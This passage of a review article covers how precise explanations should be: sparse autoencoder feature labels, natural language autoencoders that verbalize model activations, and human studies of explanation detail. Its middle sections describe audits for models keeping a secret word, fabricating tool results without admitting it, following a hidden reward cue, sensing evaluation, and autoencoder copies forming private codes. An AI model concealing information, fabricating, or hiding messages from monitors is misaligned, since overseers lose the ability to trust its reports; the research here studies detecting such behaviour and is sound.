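| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The first label is too broad because it covers 160 sentences that don't activate the feature, and the second is too narrow because it misses 10 that do.

Researchers disagree about whether automatic feature labels are more often too broad or too narrow. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that they tend to be too broad. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of only 0.64, which suggests that the labels are too narrow. It attributes the low recall to the labelling procedure, which uses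 the examples on which a feature fires most strongly and so misses passages on which it fires weakly.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test sentences. Suppose someone tests the label "stop" on the 40 sentences where the feature fires and 40 random sentences where it doesn't. On average, only 1.6% of the second group would contain "stop", so the test would probably include one such sentence or none, and the label's precision would appear to be about 98%. If all 40 sentences in the second group contained "stop", its precision would be 50%. Ma and colleagues therefore test labels on sentences that closely resemble those where the feature fires.

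Labels can fail in other ways. The forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a manual check of 50 automatic labels, in which 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were false or unreadable, and some described the text that came before the feature fired when the feature was about what the model would write next.

One alternative is to label a feature without example passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts the feature's direction into a language model trained to describe such directions in words. The main model's labels agreed with the existing ones for 56% of 1,000 features it had not seen in training. Because it was trained on labels that other models had written from example passages, it may also have learned some of those labels' faults.

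### One label for many features

An accurate label can still be too general to identify the feature it describes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features. On average, someone who knew only a feature's label would be as uncertain about which feature it was as if they were choosing among about seven equally likely candidates.

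The experts' notes include details that the labels leave out, such as that various "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages. The usual score doesn't penalize a label for omitting these details, because it tests each feature separately. McCann proposes comparing similar features in pairs. A judge sees one passage on which only the first feature fires and another on which only the second does, and must use the first feature's label to identify that feature's passage. If "plural nouns" fits both features, the judge can only guess.

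McCann's less demanding proposal is to divide each label's score by the number of features that share it, which would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. But anyone could avoid the penalty by wording the label differently for each feature. The sample may also exaggerate the problem, since many of the features come from the same area of grammar.

How much a shared label matters depends on what the label is used for. Someone needs to tell the 101 features apart to switch one of them off, but not to find out whether a model represents plural nouns at all.

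### Features that don't fire where they should

Sometimes the label is reasonable and the feature itself is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably features fire on passages like the ones that researchers use to label them. For each feature, they did the following:

1. They collected 15 short passages on which the feature fires.
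2. They had a language model write 10 new passages with the same meaning or pattern, without showing it any label.
3. They ran the original model on the new passages and counted how often the feature fired.

The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fired. This measure doesn't use the feature's label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

Most features had high sensitivity, but among 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check the quality of the new passages, human raters compared 62 that had failed to make the feature fire with passages that had. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. So a feature that seems to detect harmful requests may miss many of them, and reading only the passages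 on which it fires would not reveal this.

Autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages exclude rare features and those that need a long context. The exclusions removed 79% of the features in the million-feature autoencoders, so the averages don't measure how reliable most of their features are.

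One known cause is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified and named. Suppose a model represents mathematics with the direction *m* and adds another direction, *a*, when the mathematics is algebra. An activation for an algebra text then contains *m* + *a*. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

- It can have a "math" feature with direction *m* and an "algebra" feature with direction *a*, and both fire.
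- It can have an "algebra" feature with direction *m* + *a*, which fires alone.

Both ways rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two. Training penalizes using more features, so it favours the second. The "math" feature then fires on geometry and statistics but not on algebra.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. When four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned a correct feature for each. The researchers then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. Labeling that feature with the broader concept would therefore be right for only 80% of the inputs containing the concept, even though it is the obvious label.

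The researchers also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others. In one, a feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word had taken over its role. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. Switching it off had little effect if they had first removed the S direction from it.

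An accurate label for the general feature would have to list every exception, as in "words beginning with S, except 'short'". Changing the autoencoder's settings doesn't solve this. Autoencoders that used very few features at a time tended to have first-letter features that missed many words, while those that used more tended to have features that fired on words beginning with other letters.

### Turning an activation into text

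A feature label is a global explanation of one small part of a model, since it should hold for every text. A natural language autoencoder produces something much more local, a description of one activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor:

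1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation at one layer and one position. A position is a single token, meaning a word or part of a word.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error in the estimate.

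If *h* is the activation and *ĥ* the reconstructor's estimate, the error is the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The researchers report

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation),

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an estimate no better than the mean. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

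In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states repeatedly referred to Russian long before it wrote any, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

### Themes and details

The descriptions also contain many false claims. To see which kinds to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims about the input text and check them. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer might make claims at three levels:

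- a theme, such as that the text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty
- a named entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong
- a detail, such as a quotation

The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details. Even false claims were usually related to the subject. In one case, the description named a particular chronicle of the dynasty, but the text didn't mention that chronicle.

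Some of this difference arises because a general claim can be true when a more specific one is false. A text that mentions a Joseon king almost certainly concerns Korean history, but a text about Korean history need not mention a Joseon king. Similarly, "her income is below 30,000" is true whenever "her income is 26,000" is true. Readers can therefore use the finding to judge which claims are safer, but it doesn't mean that the verbalizer is especially good at themes.

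Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby positions were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to specific claims that recur. But recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer produces every description and neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so it could repeat a mistake.

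These rules were tested only on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The rules may work less well for claims about what the model was planning or suspected, which are the claims auditors care about most.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the specific claims contribute to the reconstruction, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and the score fell detectably for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions made little difference, but hiding their content words made the score collapse, so the score depended mainly on the general subject.

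The 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, Dingeto knew that a topic was in the activation, and the test detected it only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%.

One reason may be that the details aren't in the activation. Dingeto also trained simple classifiers to read facts directly from activations at single positions. After a correction for guessing, the classifiers recovered the general subject about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6%. If an activation encodes that the subject is a Korean king but not which one, the most specific honest description is "a Korean king", because a verbalizer that adds a name is guessing.

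### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding vagueness

One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for true claims and penalize it for false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. When they applied the penalty throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged.

One example is an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder's description placed the event at two other universities, Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The autoencoder trained for accuracy throughout gave a true description, an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", but it would fit thousands of other texts.

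Bazzani and Mossing then confined the accuracy reward to a short final phase. They trained for 500 rounds in the ordinary way and added the reward for 50 more. A language model scored each description from 1 to 9 by checking its claims against the text so far and against several possible continuations. Its instructions gave high credit for claims that were both specific and correct, and almost none for vague truths. If *s* is the judge's score, the extra reward was

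0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4.

The researchers chose the constant so that this term accounted for roughly half the variation in the total reward. Accuracy rose substantially, while the average vagueness score, also assigned by a language model, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The autoencoder became less likely to report concepts that they had artificially added to the activations, but they saw no meaningful decline on their other tests.

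The result is encouraging, but a verbalizer can raise its accuracy score by dropping its riskier claims, because the score is the number of correct claims about the text divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Precision has the same weakness in tests of self-explanations. The same language model supplied the reward and judged both accuracy and vagueness, so some of the improvement could reflect that model's biases.

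Another option is to reward detail directly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) illustrate two ways a description can fail, using a sentence about a 2002 awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner. "An award ceremony was held" is too generic, while a description that names the wrong host is specific but false. They trained a model to reconstruct the original text from an activation, and rewarded reconstructions that let another model answer one question about the general meaning and one about a detail. A third reward favoured correct names and numbers.

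The method beat the best earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on general meaning and 9.3 on details, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. But the texts became repetitive. In the version with the largest gain on general meaning, repeated phrases made up at least half of the text in 37% of outputs, compared with 1.5% before this training. The method also recovers the content of the input, which is useful only when the question is about the input.

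### How many positions to describe at once

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens, since each activation needs a description of around 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tested a method that takes less compute, in which they average the activations over *w* neighbouring positions and describe the average. A larger *w* makes the description less local, much as a larger kernel width does in LIME.

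They tried this on two kinds of hidden information. The first test used models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. A judge read each description and made three guesses at the word. In the second test, Qwen3-8B had to do clerical jobs, such as finding a citation, that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which it made up an answer without admitting it, and a judge checked whether descriptions of that passage indicated a fabrication.

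Recovery of the secret word fell steadily as *w* grew. Detection of the fabrication rose until the window was longer than the fabricated passage, then fell.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a signal is equally strong at *L* consecutive positions and absent elsewhere. If a window of *w* positions overlaps the signal as much as possible, the signal is present at *L*/*w* of the averaged positions, or at all of them if the window is no longer than the signal.

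| Positions averaged | Signal at 1 position | Signal at 16 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 16 | 6% | 100% |
| 64 | 2% | 25% |

The secret word is like the signals in the first column, because descriptions mentioned it far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. The fabrication is like those in the second column, because its signal is spread across a passage. Widening the window up to the length of that passage keeps the whole signal and averages out what is specific to each word, so detection improved.

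No single width suits every question, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding won't know how long the signal lasts, so it makes sense to try several. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version on a mixture of widths, and it recovered the secret word from wide windows better than a version trained only on single positions did. The fabrication results varied a lot between training runs, so the rise and fall is better evidence than any exact width.

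### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that a description explains anything. In their example, a description reports that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words identifies the activation and may be enough for the reconstruction. The remark about bad news is a claim about what the activation does. Deleting that remark, or replacing it with a false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, might leave the reconstruction just as good.

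Adding detail to a description doesn't help if the detail only identifies the thing described. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas. If a model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the second phrase shows how Texas entered the calculation.

Other results support this objection. In Dingeto's experiments with artificial stories and marketplaces, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five ordinary training runs. A private code is false wording that the reconstructor has learned to interpret, as if two people had agreed that "fine weather" means "sell". When a separately trained reconstructor was given the same descriptions, most of the coded wording stopped affecting the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders, where translating descriptions into French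 lowered the score only slightly. But Bazzani and Mossing found that during long training, reconstructions kept improving while descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and took the difference:

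Δ = (activation from the edited text) − (activation from the original text).

The researchers then added a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and also replaced related words such as "carrot". With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

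That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made the model more likely to say that word. A second test avoids this problem. A user asked the model for an odd number, but a hidden instruction implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the steered model gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur on the public version of the model.

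Šekrst and Geld accept that these tests show a causal connection between the activation and the choice, but deny that they show what the activation is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a belief about the reward, but a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer would respond to the same steering.

They are right about the reconstruction score and that "belief" goes beyond the evidence. But the steering result is stronger evidence than the score, because a particular change altered the model's behaviour in the direction the description implied. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or change the model's answer, even if "belief" is the wrong word. The choice of word matters more when an auditor has to decide whether a model was deceiving someone. A further test could use a new prompt in which a belief about rewards and a memory of the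 instructions would lead to different answers.

The same dispute affects tests for whether a model suspects that it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned evaluation more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represented only artificial wording would follow the same pattern. That explains both results well, but it fits a third less easily. When the researchers steered the model with the difference between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt, mentions of evaluation rose or fell accordingly. Even so, a representation of the topic of testing could produce that result without the model suspecting anything.

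Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing the explanatory ones by steering. An auditor would edit an explanatory claim and reconstruct the activation. If the activation didn't change, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified. If it did, they would steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim implied. A claim as vague as "the model is considering its answer" would fail at the last step because it implies no particular change in behaviour.

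## Testing the level of detail on people

Steering a model can show whether a description matches what happens inside it, but finding out how much detail readers need takes an experiment with readers. The legal experts who assessed explanations of a refused loan, for example, could only guess what an ordinary customer would understand. Researchers running such experiments have mostly asked people which explanation they like, though some recorded how people felt and others tested what they understood. These measures can give different results. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made the volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate.

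### Choosing for an imagined customer

Ramon and colleagues measured which explanations people liked, using a technique from marketing research that estimates which properties of a product attract buyers. Each question described an imagined customer, such as Vero, who sees an advert because of her browsing history. Respondents picked which of two explanations for the advert they would prefer if they were Vero. The explanations differed in format, length and specificity, using either concrete features such as "fashionata.com" or abstract ones such as "fashion". Each abstract feature replaced exactly one concrete feature, so making a list more abstract didn't shorten it.

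Because the two explanations differed in several ways at once, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects. The model gives each property a part-worth, a number for how much that property adds to an explanation's appeal. The part-worths of concrete and abstract features add up to zero, so if concrete features have a part-worth of β, abstract ones have −β. For two explanations that are otherwise equally appealing,

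probability of choosing the concrete one = e^(2β) / (1 + e^(2β)).

A β of zero means a 50% chance. The average part-worths work out as follows:

| Decision explained | β for concrete features | Chance of choosing concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | −0.174 | 41% |
| Refused loan (first study) | 0.340 | 66% |
| Laptop loan, granted | 0.493 | 73% |
| Laptop loan, refused | 0.499 | 73% |
| Mortgage, granted | 0.483 | 72% |
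| Mortgage, refused | 0.661 | 79% |

The first two rows come from 216 people who judged both adverts and loan refusals. The other four come from a second study, in which each of 960 people judged one kind of loan decision.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted the reversal from construal level theory. Adverts usually reach people before they have decided to buy anything, when they think in general terms, whereas loan applicants have already acted and think more concretely. Bad news and high stakes can't account for the loan result, since people in the second study preferred concrete features in all four conditions. But adverts and loans differ in other ways too. For instance, a list of the websites someone has visited may feel intrusive, which would also lead people to prefer "fashion" as an explanation.

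Respondents also took the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. One asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents is the tempting answer, but the right one is five. For refused loans in the first study, a score one standard deviation above average raised β by 0.199 and the chance of choosing concrete features from 66% to about 75%. The second study found the same tendency in all four conditions, but there was no clear effect for adverts. Critics consider the test too close to a measure of numeracy, so skill with numbers may explain part of this effect.

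The respondents were stating preferences on behalf of somebody else. People tend to assume that others share their tastes, so the answers probably reflect the respondents' own tastes, but none of them had just been refused a loan, and none had to use the explanations. For refused loans, they showed no significant preference for counterfactual explanations over ranked lists of features, although only counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision.

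### Exact figures and obscure ones

In *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* (2017), Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues also measured how much people liked explanations, in this case of ordinary events. In one experiment, 61 people read a news report about a landslide and rated three explanations of it on a slider from poor to excellent. The abstract explanation gave the causes as a steep slope, sparse vegetation and fine sandy particles. The concrete one put the slope at 37 degrees, the vegetation at 13% of the hill and the particles at 2/64 of an inch. The third added irrelevant facts to the concrete one, such as that the particles were light brown and the hill was five miles north of a festival.

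Participants rated the abstract version lowest, though it should have been rated highest if, as some philosophers hold, a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference. They rated the version with irrelevant facts about as highly as the concrete one, even though they also rated those facts as having very little to do with the landslide. Another 61 people gave the same pattern of ratings for explanations of a poor strawberry harvest.

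The researchers then used shorter explanations that differed in only one detail, with 12 events in each experiment:

| Alternative to the concrete explanation | People | Concrete | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more abstract term | 60 | 77.07 | 67.26 |
| An added irrelevant detail | 61 | 76.23 | 69.65 |
| An added irrelevant detail (new events) | 44 | 74.66 | 73.71 |
| A more abstract term, where the concrete one was obscure | 36 | 68.18 | 82.50 |

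In the first row, people preferred "eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic" to "an excessive amount of alcohol" as the explanation of a road accident. In the last row, they preferred the abstract explanation. There, a fire might be explained concretely by ethyl chloride or abstractly by a highly flammable material. Most people can tell that eight vodka shots is too many, but not that ethyl chloride burns easily. The irrelevant details lowered ratings in one of these experiments and made no significant difference in the other.

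If Ana doesn't know the bank's income threshold, "Your income is 26,000" is a little like "ethyl chloride" to her. But people may not rate an explanation much higher just because it gives a threshold. When Bechlivanidis and colleagues added ranges to the abstract explanations in the first experiment, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", the ratings didn't change. Ana might therefore prefer a letter that gives her own income to one that gives only the 30,000 threshold, although the threshold would be more useful to her.

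The raters also had the facts of each event, so they could see that the concrete explanation matched them. A bank customer often can't see the data the model used, and may react differently to exact figures.

### When people ask for detail

Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, asked 58 people how detailed they wanted explanations of everyday software to be. This was a survey about browsers and office programs, not AI. It offered five levels of detail, each with an example about inserting an image into a document:

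| Level chosen | Browser | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Very little detail | 11 | 9 |
| Little detail | 14 | 8 |
| Detailed | 23 | 29 |
| Very detailed | 7 | 5 |
| Extremely detailed | 2 | 2 |

The middle level was the most popular for both browsers and office programs, though for browsers only 40% chose it and 44% chose a lower level. Obaidi and colleagues also gave everyone a short quiz about each kind of software and found almost no correlation between the score and the preferred level (−0.03 for browsers and −0.07 for office programs). With so few people, most of them men and many of them students, the survey could easily have missed a modest link.

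The answers are also hard to interpret as preferences about specificity. The examples got longer from one level to the next, and the longest described extra functions, such as custom scripts, instead of describing the same function more precisely. Someone who chose the middle level may have wanted a medium length, or may have avoided the extremes of the scale. Participants also did not have to use the software afterwards.

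People's existing beliefs also affect their preferences. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 135 of 698 people gave reasons that depended on whether an explanation mentioned a feature they already considered important or unnecessary. Some thought that age, gender and marital status should not affect a decision. A concrete explanation gives readers more to agree or disagree with, so an experiment with only a few examples may measure opinions about the features mentioned instead of a preference for detail.

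### Liking a precise explanation that shows a fault

People may even fail to object when an explanation shows a model using something it shouldn't. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. The explanation was a set of five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five showed somebody close to the tracks, this implied that the AI was using distance, whereas varying distances implied that it wasn't.

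The photographs could match the original in the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, which are relevant to danger, and in the background, which wasn't. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

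Ratings were not lower when the background stayed the same. They should have been, because an AI that relies on the background could fail at another location. An instruction video had even warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will recognise other images. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated the two kinds of background within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred varied ones.

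Participants rated the AI but weren't asked which features it used. Some may have noticed the repeated background without thinking it mattered. Either way, a developer who chose explanations by how favourably people rated the AI would have no reason to prefer the ones that showed it working properly.

### How passengers felt

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, measured participants' feelings. The 39 participants each took three drives of about four minutes in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The simulated car drove itself and explained aloud what it was doing. In the abstract drive, it called every car, van, motorbike and bicycle a "vehicle", every pedestrian a "road user", and every traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving the light's colour.

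In the other two drives, the explanations were specific, such as "stopping because traffic light is red on my lane". The researchers inserted errors into 1 of the 22 explanations in one drive and 12 of the 24 in the other, roughly matching target error rates of 5% and 50%. The car might call another car a van, or report that a green light was switched off. These errors never affected the driving. After each drive, passengers answered questions on seven-point scales, with these average results:

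| | Abstract | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over the driving | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

The paper's data don't support the claim in its abstract that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were rare, and less safe with vague ones that hid errors. Perceived safety differed by only 0.04 points between the drive with vague explanations and the one with specific explanations and few errors, which was not a significant difference. The difference between the drive with vague explanations and the one with many errors was larger, but also not significant.

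The clearest result comes from the two specific drives, which gave equally detailed explanations. Passengers were significantly more anxious when half of the explanations were wrong than when there was a single error. After the drive with more errors, 25 of the 39 passengers described the explanations as implausible, compared with 3 after the other drive.

The effect of vague wording is harder to determine because it also hid errors. "Vehicle ahead" is true whether the car has correctly recognised a van or mistaken it for another kind of vehicle. One passenger wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanation was correct. If passengers are calmer with abstract explanations than with specific ones that are often wrong, the reason could be either the lack of detail or the lack of noticeable mistakes. Omeiza and colleagues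 did not define an error rate for the abstract drive, and changing it would not have changed what passengers heard.

That may be harmless for a passenger who can't intervene, if the errors don't affect the driving. But a remote operator who may have to take control needs to know that the car is confusing pedestrians with cyclists.

An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), doesn't provide independent support because it appears to report two of the 2024 study's three drives. Its 39 participants match that study's in age range and sex, and the averages are identical. It compared a drive with abstract explanations to one with specific explanations and 5% errors. It found no significant difference in safety (*p* = 0.872) or anxiety (*p* = 0.423), but a stronger wish to take over with specific explanations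 (*p* = 0.037).

That last result is fragile. The 2024 paper multiplied its *p*-values by three to allow for comparing three drives, which would turn 0.037 into 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. That paper reports a significant difference in the wish to take over only between the abstract drive and the one with 50% errors. The 2023 paper also concludes that both kinds of explanation made passengers feel safer, but neither paper included a drive without explanations for comparison.

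### What people understood

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a music recommender and tested how well people understood it. The recommender first found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with a set of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to their recommendations, read explanations on paper and described why they thought the system had picked each song.

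The explanations varied in soundness, meaning how truthfully each part described the system, and completeness, meaning how much of the system they described. The soundest ones showed a sample of the real decision trees. The least sound ones replaced the trees with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete ones listed 15 similar listeners instead of 5, and added the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

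Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They expected explanations of medium soundness and completeness to work best, because the fullest explanations might overwhelm people. But three of the four highest scores came from people who received the fullest explanations, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom.

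People with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. They concentrated on the complicated decision trees and had little to show them how the trees fitted into the whole. People in the two groups with the soundest explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more information 7.0 times each on average, compared with 3.3 times for the others.

People given complete but unsound explanations understood more, yet they gave the three lowest trust ratings. One was puzzled that the explanation repeatedly cited only loudness, and never energy or anything else. This suspicion was justified, because the real system did use other features.

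Both properties differ from specificity. Adding a flow chart covers more of the system without describing any part more exactly, and replacing 100 trees with one rule loses accuracy as well as detail. The groups had only four or five people each, and the groups given fuller explanations had more correct facts to repeat. Nobody was asked to predict which songs the system would recommend next.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested people on new cases in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with an explanation, then classified six new ones without explanations. In a simplified version of the flower task, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers need water if they grow in water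 or mud, but not if they grow in sand.

One group saw the full explanation. The researchers shortened it for the others in one or both of two ways:

- Clustering replaced a particular value with a group that has the same effect, so "water" became "water or mud".
- Removal left out a condition that never distinguished the cases, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them.

Clustering significantly improved accuracy, and removal significantly reduced the time people took to answer. These results favour abstraction, but the two methods change the information in different ways. Someone who reads that a flower has a scent because it grows in water has to work out whether growing in mud would also give it a scent. The clustered explanation, "water or mud", includes that information. It is less specific about the flower in the example but gives more information about other flowers.

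Removing a condition from an explanation is safe only within the chosen region. Saribatur and colleagues identified irrelevant conditions by checking them against all the cases in each task, so the test couldn't include a flower where a removed condition mattered. If a flower without spiky leaves had appeared, people with the shorter explanation would have had no reason to reject it.

### Longer and more persuasive explanations

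Experiments with language models have tested the length and persuasiveness of explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy. People who saw only the predictions already followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower and decision times more variable.

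Explanations can improve decisions, however. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. For people who see its answers,

accuracy = 0.6 × (how often they accept a correct answer) + 0.4 × (how often they correct a wrong one).

With predictions alone, people accepted 62.5% of the correct answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 48.5%. The predictions were right 60% of the time, so relying on them more can't raise accuracy beyond that. People reached 72.5% with explanations from a language model, compared with 55.5% with explanations written by experts. To reach 72.5%, they must have corrected at least 31% of the wrong answers, even if they accepted every correct one. Explanations may have helped so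 much because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument about it.

None of these three experiments isolates specificity, and language-model explanations may differ from expert ones in much more than detail.

The best length can also depend on whether people read or hear the explanation. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), 75 people in each condition judged whether a question-answering system was right. Longer explanations improved their judgments when shown on screen but worsened them when spoken, and people perceived the same explanation as longer when they heard it. Results from the driving simulator, where explanations were spoken, may therefore not apply to a letter that Ana can reread.

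### A test that isolates specificity

Ana's bank could run an experiment in which only the specificity of the wording changes. Suppose participants know that every applicant in the experiment has been in their job for at least a year. Among these applicants, the model refuses exactly those with a low income and high debts. Half the participants get an abstract letter and half get an exact one:

- "Your income is too low and your debts are too high for this loan."
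- "Your income is below 30,000 and your debts take more than 40% of it."

Both letters have 14 words, give two reasons and cover the same region.

The bank also has to control how many errors participants can notice, which is not the same as how many there are. An outdated record like the one of Ana's car loan, which put her debts at 45% of her income instead of 36%, is noticeable only in the exact letter. If the records show high debts for someone who has none, either letter would look wrong. The experiment therefore needs three versions of each letter:

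| Errors in the bank's records | Noticeable in the abstract letter | Noticeable in the exact letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| High debts for someone with none | Yes | Yes |
| 45% instead of 36% | No | Yes |

If errors are equally common in both letters, any difference between the letters in the first two rows must come from the wording. The last row measures the effect of vague wording hiding errors, which the driving study couldn't separate from the effect of lacking detail.

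Each participant would play one applicant and say how much they liked the letter. They would then predict the model's decisions about new applicants from the same region and give their confidence in each prediction. Everyone would have to answer every question, so that guessing more often isn't mistaken for better understanding. Another group would make the same predictions without a letter, to show how well people predict from common sense.

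The choice of new applicants can bias the experiment. For someone with an income of 32,000 and debts of 45%, participants with the exact letter can work out that the model will accept the application, while the others have to guess. Using only such cases would favour the exact letter. The experiment should also include applicants for whom both letters lead to the same answer, such as someone with an income of 90,000 and no debts, to test whether the figures slow people down or confuse them.

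After making their predictions, participants would rate their letter again. Comparing the two ratings would show whether people who liked an explanation at first still like it after trying to use it.

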